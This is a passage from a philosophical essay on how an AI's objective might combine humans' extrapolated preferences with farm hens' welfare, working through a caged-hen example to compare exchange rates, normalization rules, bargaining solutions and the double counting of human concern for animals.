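Suppose people would give 0.1 preference units for each hedonic unit while they are above −3 on the human scale, and 1 unit for each hedonic unit below that. To value a hen's pain, the AI has to work out which human pain it resembles. If *r* is 0.3, the caged hen at −6 feels like a person at −1.8, which is above the −3 threshold. The reform is then worth 0.15 per hen, or 15 in total. The people lose 20, so Keep wins. If *r* is 1, the caged hen feels like a person at −6, and the reform is worth 3.2 per hen, or 320 in total, so Reform wins. The sanctuary would add only 30 more, because it mostly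 replaces mild discomfort with pleasure, and the people would lose another 80.

When *e* depends on intensity, *r* affects both the size of the hen's feeling and the value of *e*. Multiplying an average *e* by *r* would have given a different answer. If *e* rises with intensity, the AI also focuses on the worst suffering, which many people would think is right.

### Hedonists, ascetics and people who want to stay alive

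In the earlier hedonistic version of the farm, each person had a hedonic welfare of 5 with the cages and 2 with the sanctuary, a gap of 3 units. The gap in preference utility is 10. If *e* is 0.5, feelings account for only 1.5 of those 10 units. The other 8.5 come from the person's other goals, such as running a business or keeping a family tradition going.

For a hedonist, feelings would have to account for all 10, so her *e* would be 10/3, or about 3.3. With *r* at 0.3, *k* would be about 1, and Sanctuary would win. So a community of hedonists would give hens nearly seven times as much weight as its neighbours do, although the hens feel the same in both places.

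People also differ in how they weigh pain against staying alive. One person might give up a healthy year of life to escape a year at −5, while another would do so only to escape four such years. If a healthy year is the common unit of preference, the second person's *e* is a quarter of the first's. If the first person's *e* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3, *k* is 0.15 for the first and 0.0375 for the second, and that difference is enough to switch the farm from Reform to Keep. A hedonist would value the extra year only for how it felt.

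Better-informed people might agree more about how much pain matters, but extrapolation may not remove all of these differences, because some come from moral and religious views that could survive any amount of reflection. St. Jules doubts that a utilitarian's preferences can be compared with those of someone who believes in absolute duties, because he doubts that their moral theories can be compared. The extrapolated values of *e* may therefore stay far apart, but the hybrid still needs a single number.

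Extrapolation could drive *e* to zero. If all ten people became ascetics who on reflection didn't mind their own pain, *k* would be zero and the hens would count for nothing, though they would hurt as much as before. This is a strange result for an objective whose main advantage over Yudkowsky's was that the hens wouldn't depend on human goodwill. Although the two-step rate doesn't depend on how people feel about hens, it does depend on how they feel about pain. A defender could set *e* using a fixed group, such as people who have suffered a lot and aren't ascetics, but she would then be relying on her own judgment about whose attitude to pain is right.

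### Whether a human price fits a hen's pain

Even when people agree on how much they would give up to avoid pain, their choices may reflect thoughts that hens don't have. A patient may accept a painful treatment partly because she knows why it hurts and when it will end, which a caged hen doesn't know about her own pain. On the other hand, people dread future pain and dwell on past pain, perhaps more than hens do, and some of what they would give up is to avoid that distress. A careful study could try to isolate the raw feeling, but human choices about pain nearly always involve thoughts about it too.

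St. Jules's series *Welfare and moral weights* raises the further problem that suffering may not be the opposite of pleasure. He thinks suffering is probably unpleasantness combined with a desire that grips the sufferer's attention. If so, people may trade relief from suffering and added pleasure against other goals at different rates, and the hybrid needs both rates. Suppose *e* is 0.5 for welfare below the neutral point and 0.1 for welfare above it. Moving a hen from −1 to +2 is then worth 0.7*r*, less than half of what a constant *e* of 0.5 would give. Sanctuary would beat Reform only if *r* were above about 1.14, instead of 0.53.

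According to the series, comparisons of welfare also get vaguer as two beings become less alike. There may be no exact fact about whether a hen's feelings are 20% or 50% as intense as a person's. On the farm, this would matter if *e* were 1, because Reform wins at 20% and Sanctuary wins at 50%, but not if *e* were 0.5, because Reform wins at both.

St. Jules also considers what follows if such comparisons are impossible. One approach is to keep only the options where making anyone better off would make someone else worse off, but all three options on the farm pass that test. Another is to rescale each individual's welfare by its own range or variance, so that every human and every hen has about the same amount at stake. He guesses this would favour animals, since there are so many of them.

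## Rescaling both inputs by formula

If nobody can find out how a hen's feelings compare with a person's preferences, an AI could still put both on one scale by normalization, which means rescaling two sets of numbers by a fixed rule so that they can be added. The rule uses only the pattern of each side's scores, so nobody has to judge how much income a given amount of suffering is worth. St. Jules considers normalization as a fallback if comparisons turn out to be impossible, while some economists and philosophers defend it as a fair way to settle conflicting interests.

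### Giving every party the same range

The best-known rule, relative utilitarianism, sets each party's worst option at 0 and its best at 1 (range normalization), then adds the scores. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) shows that this is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions when people have preferences over lotteries.

On the farm, each person's scores of 10, 8 and 0 become 1, 0.8 and 0. Each hen's scores of −6, −1 and 2 become 0, 0.625 and 1, because the reform gives her 5 of the 8 units she would gain by moving from the cage to the sanctuary. The AI can then treat each of the 110 individuals as a party, or treat the people as one party and the hens as another.

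| Option | Each person | Each hen | Total per head | Total by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cages | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Reform | 0.8 | 0.625 | 70.5 | 1.425 |
| Sanctuary | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

Rescaling per head makes a person's 10 units count the same as a hen's 8, so *k* is 10/8, or 1.25, and Sanctuary wins. Rescaling by group uses the range of each group's total, which is 100 units for the people and 800 for the hens, so *k* is 100/800, or 0.125, and Reform wins.

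The reason for adding the scores comes from John Harsanyi. He argued in 1955 that if individuals and society all choose consistently among lotteries, and society favours whatever benefits someone and harms nobody, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. His argument doesn't determine the weights. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) fixes them by also requiring society to be indifferent between two options when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares.

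Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. The reform lies 80% of the way up each person's scale, so for her, moving to it from the cages is equivalent to a drop of 20 percentage points in her chance of the best outcome. Hens don't choose among lotteries, so the AI would have to use their welfare figures directly, and by those figures the reform raises each hen's welfare by 62.5 points.

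The farm doesn't meet all the assumptions of these proofs. Karni and Weymark assume that for each individual there is some choice that matters to her and to nobody else, which isn't true of ten people with identical scores. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) drops that assumption, but its theorems require at least 2*n* + 4 possible alternatives for *n* individuals, or 224 for the farm's 110. These gaps are technical, and someone could accept the rule for the farm because it has good properties elsewhere.

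### Equal variance and equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, think the range rule can give one party far too much influence. Their methods are for comparing people's utilities, and for comparing moral theories when someone is unsure which is true. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a kind of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Under the range rule, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth. She would have to do so even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%.

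The range rule doesn't account for how a party's scores spread out between the extremes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalize the variance, the average squared distance of a party's scores from their mean. A person's scores on the farm have a mean of 6, a variance of 18.7, and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 4.32. A hen's have a mean of −1.67 and a standard deviation of 3.30. Dividing each party's scores by its standard deviation makes *k* equal to 4.32/3.30, or 1.31, per head and 0.13 by group. The winners are the same as under the range rule.

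Their argument for variance starts from a principle of equal say, which requires that parties with equal weight get equal influence on decisions. They make this precise in two ways.

One is geometric. A person's scores for the three options are the coordinates of a point in space, (10, 8, 0). A party that scored every option the same would have no influence, so a party's influence is the distance from its point to the nearest point with equal coordinates. For the person that point is (6, 6, 6), at a distance of about 7.5. For the hen the distance is about 5.7, and the ratio is again 1.31. In general, this straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, but other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules. Taking the largest gap along any single axis gives the range rule.

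The other argument draws on voting theory. Suppose nobody knows yet what the other parties want or how much weight they will have. Giving one party slightly more weight will occasionally change the decision in its favour. The parties have equal say if this extra weight would bring each of them the same expected benefit, measured by its own scores. Only the variance rule achieves this. If one counts how often the decision changes but ignores how much the party gains, equal say instead requires equalizing the average gap between pairs of options.

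So the case for variance is strong only if one accepts particular interpretations of "say". Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge this and tentatively conclude that variance is best because it is the only rule both approaches support.

### How an option nobody would choose changes the result

The theorem about groups without a common unit doesn't apply to the rescaling rules because they let other options affect how two options compare. Peitler and Schlag defend this with an example from Pearce. Someone must choose between *x* and *y* for five kindergarten children. Four prefer *x*, which gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only *y* would cure. If the chooser knows only how each child ranks *x* and *y*, *x* seems better by four to one. Considering outcomes in which one of the other four dies instead, even though they aren't available,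 shows that a single toy is a tiny part of what those children care about.

The sanctuary gives the same kind of context in the farm case, because it shows that under the reform a person loses only a fifth of what she could lose. But other context can be irrelevant, or added deliberately to sway the result.

Suppose the AI is given a fourth option, a factory that would bring each person 10, the same as the cages, but leave each hen at −40. This drops the assumption that −10 is the worst a hen can feel. The factory is no better than the cages for people and far worse for the hens, so no one would choose it. But it is now the hens' worst option, so their scores become 0 for the factory, 0.81 for the cages, 0.93 for the reform and 1 for the sanctuary. By group, Keep now wins with 1.81 against 1.73 for Reform. Per head, Reform wins with 100.9 against 100 for Sanctuary.

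Adding a much worse option does not change how the hens feel in any of the original options or what people want. Yet proposing one would be enough for a business that wanted to keep its cages.

Changing to another formula doesn't help here. In 1970 Sen objected that the range rule is only one of several equally symmetrical rules, and gave an alternative that comes to the same thing as equalizing the gap between a party's average and worst options. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't use the gap between the average and the best. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both, because each treats a party with a few terrible options differently from its mirror image with a few wonderful ones. The values of *k* under all the rules they discuss are:

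| What the rule makes equal | Per head | By group | Per head, with factory | By group, with factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Variance | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Average gap between pairs of options | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Average distance from the median option | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| Best minus average | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
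| Average minus worst | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Winner | Sanctuary | Reform | Reform | Keep cages |

On this farm, the outcome depends on whether the factory is on the list and who counts as a party, and the choice of which statistic to equalize makes almost no difference.

### Which options should set the scale

One could leave the factory out by counting only serious options, but then someone has to decide which options are serious. Peitler and Schlag make this criticism of an earlier version of relative utilitarianism, in which the planner chooses the relevant set. A planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking that set. Their own conditions allow the set to be either the options actually on offer or every possible alternative.

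Rescaling over only the available options gives strange results when there are two. If the choice is between Keep and Reform, Keep gets 1 and Reform gets 0 for every person, and the reverse for every hen, no matter how much each would gain. Weighting the two groups equally then always produces a tie, while weighting each individual equally produces a majority vote, which the 100 hens win.

It can also make the AI's choices cyclical, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove. To apply their case to animals, suppose each of 40 people, 30 hens and 30 ducks counts as one party. The people like plan C best and A least, the hens like A best and B least, and the ducks like B best and C least. When offered two plans at a time, the AI picks B over A by 70 to 30, C over B by 70 to 30, and A over C by 60 to 40.

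They therefore prefer to set the scale once, across all the decisions someone might face. This also lets some decisions matter more to one party than to another. For example, housing affects much of what can happen to a hen, while the farm may affect only a small part of what can happen to a person.

The range rule is hard to apply because the AI would need to know everything that could happen. Suppose a hen's welfare can run from −40 to 10, and the 10 units at stake for a person are a tenth of the distance between the worst and best that could ever happen to her livelihood. Applied by group, the range rule then gives a *k* of 0.2 and Reform wins. If those 10 units are only a twentieth of that distance, *k* is 0.4 and Sanctuary wins. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that such a scale is hard to use. They say they are describing what makes a choice correct, not giving a method for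 making one, but the AI on the farm needs a method.

The variance rule also needs a probability for each option, and the result can depend on how the AI assigns probabilities to options that are practically the same. Suppose the AI uses the variance rule per head with the factory on the list, so that *k* is about 0.24 and Reform wins. If somebody then lists the sanctuary twice, once with a green fence and once with a brown one, and every option on the list gets equal probability, *k* rises to 0.29 and Sanctuary wins. The two sanctuaries could split the probability of a single option, but the AI would need to know which differences to ignore.

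This worries Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord but came to favour a different formula from theirs. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he finds that the range rule, which he calls the "dumbest", has the best formal properties, including that copies of an option don't affect it. Yet the rule he likes most is the one that equalizes the gap between the average and the best option, since an agent's job is to get from a random result to the best one.

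A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed making one dollar worth the same under every theory, which would be less sensitive to remote possibilities. The objection raised in the discussion was that some theories place no value on dollars, and the suggested fix was to use a broad basket of resources. Hens don't care about dollars either. They do care about space and feed, but someone would have to decide which basket for hens is equivalent to which basket for people, which again requires a judged rate. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the range rule a little more loosely, as setting a "good" option at one and a "bad" option at zero. Fixing those two reference points for hens and for people would stop the factory from moving the scale, but it would also fix *k* by hand.

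### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining that needs no common unit. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement. The rule multiplies the parties' gains over their fallbacks and selects the option with the largest product. If an assessor makes every hen score 100 times larger, every product becomes 100 times larger and the ranking stays the same. Only proportional changes in gains matter, so doubling one party's gain exactly offsets halving another's.

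Nash's rule needs a starting point for each side, and on the farm the starting point decides the result. Suppose each side starts from its own worst outcome, which is Sanctuary for the people and Keep, with its cages, for the hens. One person and one hen then gain 10 and 0 under Keep, 8 and 5 under Reform, and 0 and 8 under Sanctuary. The products are 0, 40 and 0, so Reform wins. It wins whether the rule counts individuals or groups, because each of the other options leaves one side with no gain.

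But a side's worst outcome depends on the list of options. When the list includes the factory, a hen gains 34 from the cages and 39 from the reform. Keep then wins by group, with 10 × 34 = 340 against 8 × 39 = 312.

A rule closer to real bargaining would start from what happens if the parties don't agree. On this farm, the cages would stay. With Keep as the fallback, each person loses 2 under the reform and 10 under the sanctuary, so no change benefits both sides and the hens remain in their cages. If the law closed the farm by default, the sanctuary would remain for the same reason. The worker and employer who bargain over a wage in Peitler and Schlag's example can both walk away, but a hen can't, and she has nothing to withhold. Bargaining rules reflect what each side could do without the other, which is a poor basis for deciding what people owe to animals in their power.

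Using the hens' neutral point as zero would avoid depending on anyone's bargaining position, but a product makes no sense when some of the numbers are negative. A person at 8 and a hen at −1 give −8. If the person rises to 9 and the hen stays at −1, the product falls to −9, so a gain that harms nobody counts as a loss. With two hens the minus signs cancel, so two hens at −6 contribute 36 while two hens at −1 contribute 1. For the cages, the per-head product would be hugely positive on a farm with 100 hens and hugely negative on a farm with 99.

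A defender could measure the hens' gains from a floor below the worst life a hen can have, so that no gain is ever negative. The depth of the floor would then serve the same function as *k*. If the people's zero stays at the sanctuary and each group counts as one party, Reform wins with any floor between −6 and −26, and Keep wins with any floor below −26.

Peitler and Schlag object instead that Nash's rule isn't rational by the usual standards for choices among lotteries. Suppose the AI must choose between Keep and Sanctuary, with each side's worst outcome as its fallback. The product of the two sides' gains is 0 under either option. A coin toss between them gives each person an expected gain of 5 and each hen an expected gain of 4, for a product of 20. The AI would therefore toss a coin rather than choose either option, and once the coin had landed it would have the same reason to toss again.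 Someone who cares about fairness may accept the first toss because it gives both sides a chance, but the second is harder to defend.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another bargaining rule in 1975 that gives both parties the same share of the most they could gain. With all three original options and the same fallbacks, the rule produces a lottery with about an 85% chance of the reform and a 15% chance of the sanctuary, which gives each side about 68% of its maximum gain. Peitler and Schlag raise the same objection to this rule, which also depends on the fallbacks and the list of options.

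### Differences in how much is at stake

The rescaling rules are neutral about units but still build in a judgment about how much hens matter. Karni and Weymark say that their scale expresses a moral judgment, which treats individuals as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on ethical principle and not on scientific demonstration.

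This principle is attractive among humans, since few people would want a government to decide that some citizens feel more deeply than others and should therefore get more. But people disagree about how deeply different species can feel, and a rule that gives each animal the same range leaves out estimates of those differences, like those of Rethink Priorities.

If the farm kept 100 animals whose feelings really were 100 times fainter than a hen's, their rescaled scores would still be 0, 0.625 and 1, and the AI, counting per head, would still close the farm.

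The rule also changes abruptly when a party's interest falls to zero. A hen who feels the same under every option has no influence, but if one option makes even the slightest difference to her, rescaling stretches that difference to fill the whole scale from 0 to 1. It would do the same to a person's weak or muddled volition, which Yudkowsky would give less weight.

Peitler and Schlag use a market example to show the effect of measuring each group's gain as a share of the most it could gain, instead of in dollars. A firm with no costs sells to two equally large groups of customers. If it charges them 20 and 35 dollars, the first group gains 10,000 dollars compared with buying nothing, and the second gains 61,250. If the law requires a single price, the firm charges both 30 dollars, and the gains are 2,500 and 80,000. The customers' total gain is higher with one price. But the first group's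 share falls from 25% to 6%, while the second's rises only from 25% to 33%, so relative utilitarianism favours the separate prices. Peitler and Schlag defend this because the winners from a single price could compensate the losers but usually don't. This is a reasonable defence when the two groups are alike apart from how much they would pay, which isn't true of hens and people.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord list three views a defender of rescaling might hold. She might claim that the parties' stakes really are equal. She might think the stakes differ but fairness requires treating them as equal, for example to stop someone with extremely strong preferences from dominating everyone else. Or she might think there is no fact about how the stakes compare, and want an evenhanded way to reach a decision.

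Nobody has evidence for real equality between hens and people. Fairness is a better reason, but it usually means counting equal interests equally, and a doctor who treats a broken leg before a bruise isn't being unfair to the patient with the bruise. The third meaning suits the hybrid objective best. If there is no fact about how intense a hen's feelings are compared with a person's preferences, rescaling discards no information. A defender who thinks there is a fact but that it is hard to find has good reason to work with uncertain estimates instead.

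### Heads or groups

The per-head *k* is the group *k* times the number of hens per person, whichever statistic the rule equalizes. That number is ten on this farm and in the thousands on a large egg farm. So even someone who accepts equal say has to decide whether that applies to individuals or to groups.

A remark by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord gives some support to counting by group. They speculate that their methods could also combine goods that are hard to compare, such as people's well-being and the environment, so that a government gives each value equal consideration. The hybrid objective could be a similar compromise between respect for people's considered wishes and concern for animals' experiences.

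But when the AI counts by group, the number of animals doesn't affect the result. A flock of 100 hens and a flock of 100 million, with the same welfare in each option, get the same total weight, so each hen in the larger flock gets a millionth of the weight of a hen in the smaller one. Most people who care about hens would think a reform matters more if it helps more of them. The result also depends on how someone divides the people and animals into groups. If the hens live in three barns of equal size and each barn counts as a group, Keep scores 1, Reform 2.675 and Sanctuary 3, so dividing the flock changes the decision from Reform to Sanctuary. Counting each species as a group would give the animals much more weight, and counting farmers and shoppers separately would give the people more.

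Relative utilitarianism was made for individuals, and giving each individual one vote avoids these problems. But it also gives animals overwhelming influence, as St. Jules expected. If ants are sentient, they alone would outvote humanity. An AI could reduce this influence by giving each hen a fraction of a vote. On the original farm, Reform wins if a hen's vote is worth between about 0.03 and 0.21 of a person's, while Rethink Priorities' median of 0.332 for chickens would lead to Sanctuary. Choosing a fraction, however, requires judging how much a hen counts, and the formula was meant to replace that judgment.

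### An AI that can create animals

The farm has three options and a fixed number of hens, but a powerful AI could create animals, and then the scale would have no natural end.

Suppose the AI could hatch a million more hens and keep them at the sanctuary's welfare level of +2 each. The hens' total could then range from −600 to about 2,000,200. The range rule, applied by group, would make *k* about 0.00005, so the 500 units of welfare that the reform brings to the original hens would count for almost nothing. The AI could score nearly the maximum for both parties by hatching the million hens somewhere else and leaving the original hundred in their cages. Even if it never hatched them, the option of doing so would make Keep the best of the three original options.

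Giving each individual equal weight errs in the opposite direction. Suppose a potential hen scores 0 if she never exists and 2 if she lives in the sanctuary. Rescaling turns these scores into 0 and 1, so each new hen adds as much to the total as moving a person from their worst option to their best. Eleven new hens would outweigh everything that all ten people have at stake. Even if the only life available to a new hen were barely good, at +0.01, rescaling would raise that score to 1.

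The range on the people's side can also widen. If a future AI could raise each person from 10 to 1,000 on the same scale, the 10 units at stake on the farm would be 1% of that person's range. The group *k* would rise from 0.125 to 12.5, and Sanctuary would win. So a side's present interests count for less when its possible future gets better, even if that future never arrives.

If there is no upper limit, the range rule gives no answer. Peitler and Schlag note that they can't normalize unbounded utilities this way, and when they extend their theorems to infinitely many alternatives, they consider only cases where each individual has a best and a worst alternative. Karni and Weymark assume a finite list of alternatives. The variance rule works for some infinite lists, but only if very large flocks are improbable enough. If each doubling of the flock is half as probable as the last, the variance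 is infinite and *k* is zero. If each doubling is an eighth as probable, the variance is finite, but *k* then depends on the AI's guesses about flocks that have never existed.

Physical limits would cap the size of the flock, but the cap would be so large that today's hens would still hardly count. Moret's rule of counting only the beings that exist when the AI decides would remove the unhatched hens, but the scale would still change as the AI gained power over existing beings. The designers could also fix the scale permanently from the farm's options on one particular day. Then *k* would be 1.25 if they counted individuals and 0.125 if they counted groups, provided the factory wasn't among the options considered that day.

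## Human concern for animals and the risk of counting it twice

So far, people's utilities in the farm example have left out any concern for the hens, but real extrapolated volitions would include some. People who knew exactly how a caged hen feels, and had thought about it for a long time, would probably want something done. If the AI adds that wish to the human side and the hens' suffering to the animal side, the same suffering may affect the decision twice.

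Suppose each of the ten people gains 0.5 units of utility for every unit the hens' average welfare is above neutral, and loses 0.5 for every unit below.

| Option | Own interests | Concern for hens | Each person's utility | Ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cages | 10 | −3 | 7 | 70 |
| Reform | 8 | −0.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| Sanctuary | 0 | +1 | 1 | 10 |

Reform now has the highest human total, so it ranks first even if *k* is 0. Raising the hens' average welfare by one unit adds 100 units to their total welfare and gives the ten people 5 units of utility in total, or 0.05 per unit of hen welfare. The effective weight on the hens' welfare is therefore *k* + 0.05.

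This makes no difference when *k* is 0.15, because Reform wins at both 0.15 and 0.20. But if *k* is 0.25, Reform beats Sanctuary 55 to 50 when the people's concern is left out and loses 50 to 60 when it is included.

The extra weight also grows with the number of people who care, so even slight concern adds up when many people share it. If 90 neighbours with no other stake in the farm cared as much as the ten do, the concern of all 100 people would be worth 0.5 per unit of hen welfare, and Sanctuary would win even with no direct term. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, describes a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, where people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it only for themselves.

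Economists who put animals directly into cost-benefit analysis get the same formula. Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Speciesism, altruism and the economics of animal welfare*, measure an animal's benefit by what it would give up for better conditions, such as the feed a pig would trade for a larger pen. They multiply that benefit by λ + γ, where λ is the weight given to it because humans care about the animal and γ is the animal's own weight. On the farm, λ is 0.05 and γ is *k*.

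### Whether the second count is a mistake

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of counting. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) explains that he distinguished personal preferences, which are about a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what others should get. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought utilitarians should count only personal preferences. Otherwise, someone's chance of getting what he wants depends on how much other people like him, as well as on what they need for themselves.

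Applying Dworkin's rule to the farm returns the human totals to 100, 80 and 0, and *k* alone determines how much the hens matter.

H.L.A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that ignoring people's external preferences undercounts those people. Chang agrees that calling the inclusion of these preferences "double counting" begs the question, since it looks double only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

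In support of Hart's view, a defender of the hybrid can say that a person's concern for an animal is a separate fact about that person. If a hen suffers and the farmer wanted her not to, the hen is hurt and the farmer also doesn't get something he wanted. These losses fall on different beings, so an AI that counts both isn't counting the same loss twice.

But this rule would give dogs more weight than hens with equally intense feelings, because people are fonder of dogs. That is uncomfortable because if two patients need the same operation, few people think a hospital should prefer the one with more friends, although more people would grieve for him. Carlier and Treich (2020) write in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics* that how familiar animals are and how closely related they are to us may bias people's valuations of them. Extrapolation might remove some of this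 bias, but the people who know a particular hen could still care more about her than about others. Dworkin's objection therefore seems right in this case, even if the phrase "double counting" doesn't show that it is.

### Altruism in cost-benefit analysis

Economists disagree about whether to count altruistic values when they assess public projects. Paul Milgrom held that benefits should be measured by adding up what a project is worth to each person privately. Michael Hanemann replied that altruism is as legitimate a reason for valuing something as any other.

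Bergstrom shows how counting altruism can go wrong. Alice and Bob can rent a larger apartment for an extra 250 dollars a month. Alice would pay 100 dollars for a study, and Bob would pay 100 for a lounge. They are fond of each other, so each would also pay 50 for the other to have a room. The total is 300 dollars, which seems to justify the rent. But if they split the extra rent, each pays 125 for a room worth 100 and also knows that the other is paying too much, so both are worse off. The total includes each one's pleasure in the other's room but leaves out each one's regret at the other's rent.

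The same thing can happen on the farm. Suppose each person also gains 0.1 units for every unit that any of the other nine gains in income and comfort. The people's own interests then contribute 190 for Keep, 152 for Reform and 0 for Sanctuary. Adding their concern for the hens changes the totals to 160, 147 and 10, so Keep wins again if *k* is 0. An AI that counts what people want for hens but ignores what they want for one another is biased towards the hens.

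Bergstrom proves that if people care about others' well-being as those others judge it, a project whose private benefits exceed its cost can be paid for in a way that benefits everyone. Some large projects whose private benefits don't exceed their cost could also benefit everyone, because people take pleasure in one another's gains.

This result supports leaving out the ten people's concern for one another, since each person's own gains and losses are already in the sum. The case for leaving out their concern for the hens depends on *k*. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a hen no private benefit, so leaving out human concern would remove her from the calculation, and Keep would win. If *k* is positive, her own gains are in the sum, and the case is much stronger.

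Even then, the proof is about whether the winners could compensate the losers, which the hybrid doesn't require. Bergstrom says benefit-cost analysis can't settle whether to adopt a project unless someone specifies how to compare one person's gains with another's losses. In the hybrid, *k* sets how gains and losses are compared between people and hens.

Lusk and Norwood give an example in which animals' gains can't compensate people for a policy's cost. The policy is worth 20 dollars to people privately and 100 to animals, and people value each dollar of the animals' benefit at 50 cents. The benefits total 170 dollars and the cost is 150, so the policy seems worthwhile. But people pay 150 and receive benefits worth only 70. If the animals could somehow hand over their whole gain, people's pleasure in that gain, though real, would disappear, and they would still be 30 dollars short. A hybrid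 that counts both the animals' benefit and people's concern would approve this policy, while one that counts only private benefits would reject it.

### Dividing a volition into two parts

To leave out people's concern for hens, the AI has to separate that concern from everything else they want. Researchers can sometimes do this by asking, for example, what people would pay for a product that protects only themselves, and then what they would pay to protect others. Lusk and Norwood did something similar for farm animals. People in three American cities bid real money to move 1, 100 or 1,000 animals from the farming system the bidders liked less to the one they preferred, on the condition that they would never eat anything from those animals.

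Motives are harder to separate when a person has no private stake. Bergstrom describes a study that asked people why they would pay to restore wildlife populations. About 40% said they wanted to do their fair share. Others took pleasure in knowing the animals would still exist, or in having contributed to a good cause. None of these motives is simply a wish for the animals to feel better, so most of them don't duplicate a term for hedonic welfare.

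Chang thinks Dworkin excludes too much, because Dworkin would also discard personal preferences that come from moral beliefs. If an environmentalist enjoys recycling because she thinks it's right, a planner who ignored this enjoyment would have a reason to make her recycle less. Hanemann notes that when Catholics ate fish out of religious duty, no economist ever removed them from estimates of the demand for fish. Chang would count moral preferences about how to live one's own life but exclude those about how others should live.

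On the farm, one test is whether a person's wish would be satisfied if she sold the hens to someone who kept them in the same cages. If so, the wish is about what she does and owns, and the AI should count it. If 0.2 of her 0.5 units pass this test, and the same is true of the others, the people's concern adds 0.02 to the effective weight instead of 0.05. A wish that hens live outdoors even if they would feel better in a barn should arguably count too, because the hedonic term leaves it out.

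This division assumes that the two parts add up, but they may not. Suppose guilt reduces the value of a person's income to her by 5% for each unit the hens are below neutral. If the hens were at neutral, her income would be worth 10 units to her without the reform and 8 with it, a loss of 2. With the hens at −6, the two incomes are worth 7 and 5.6, a loss of 1.4. Either figure is a reasonable measure of her loss from the reform when the hens' gains are left out. If *k* is 0.03, the AI would keep the cages if it used the first figure and choose the reform if it used the second.

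A strict division would also undermine the reasons for extrapolating preferences. Chang notes that if satisfying an external preference counts as one of a person's own goods, every preference is personal. Dworkin therefore needs a narrower definition of personal preferences, perhaps one limited to a person's sensory or physical experiences. That would bring the human side of the objective close to hedonism and leave out the preference of the woman who wants her children to do well after her death.

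Extrapolation makes it harder to separate people's concern for others from their other preferences, because many people wish they were kinder and their extrapolated selves would be. An AI that removed this concern before extrapolating would arrive at versions of people that nobody wants to be, so it should extrapolate first and then separate the resulting preferences.

Designers can also leave the concern in and reduce *k*. If they want the hens to have a total weight of 0.15, they can set *k* at 0.10 and let people's concern supply the other 0.05. When concern follows the hens' welfare exactly, this gives the same ranking as leaving the concern out. But *k* would have to change whenever people's attitudes did. With the 90 caring neighbours, *k* would have to be −0.35. If the neighbours moved away and nobody updated *k*, the AI would treat the hens' suffering as a benefit.

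A hybrid with a direct term for animal welfare should probably leave out the part of people's concern that depends on how the hens feel, and keep people's wishes about their own conduct. The AI wouldn't have to separate the two exactly, because the whole disputed amount on this farm is only 0.05.

### Wishes that animals fare badly

External preferences can also be hostile. *Utilitarianism and Animal Cruelty* raises the possibility that people enjoy the superior status they get from exploiting animals, a pleasure that utilitarian arguments against cruelty usually ignore. Suppose each of the ten people loses 0.5 units for each one-unit rise in the hens' average welfare. The human totals become 130 for Keep, 85 for Reform and −10 for Sanctuary, and the effective weight on the hens is *k* − 0.05. At a *k* of 0.08, which would otherwise favor Reform, Keep now beats it by 82 to 77.

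Harsanyi originally excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility but kept altruism. He argued that utilitarian morality is based on concern for others, so it can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another out of malice. According to Chang, he later accepted Dworkin's view that all external preferences should be excluded. Chang adds that reducing the weight of hostile preferences isn't enough, because a large enough crowd could still outweigh the victims. With *k* at 0.15, 30 people as hostile as these ten would cancel the hens' welfare. If the AI counted their hostility at a tenth of its strength, it would take 300.

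Extrapolation should remove some of this hostility, as it removed Fred's wish to kill Steve, but may not remove all of it. The way the AI combines people's volitions also matters. Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of a bargaining method in which the AI picks one person at random to decide everything if people can't agree. If 1% of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they could demand control of the entire future in return for not creating it. Adding up volitions gives hostile people less power than this, but leaving their hostility out is safer.

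Most harm to farm animals comes from how people satisfy their personal preferences, not from hostility. Egg farmers want income and their customers want cheap eggs, and the AI should count these preferences. It also needs to give weight to the welfare of the hens that suffer as a result.

### Leaving out the direct term

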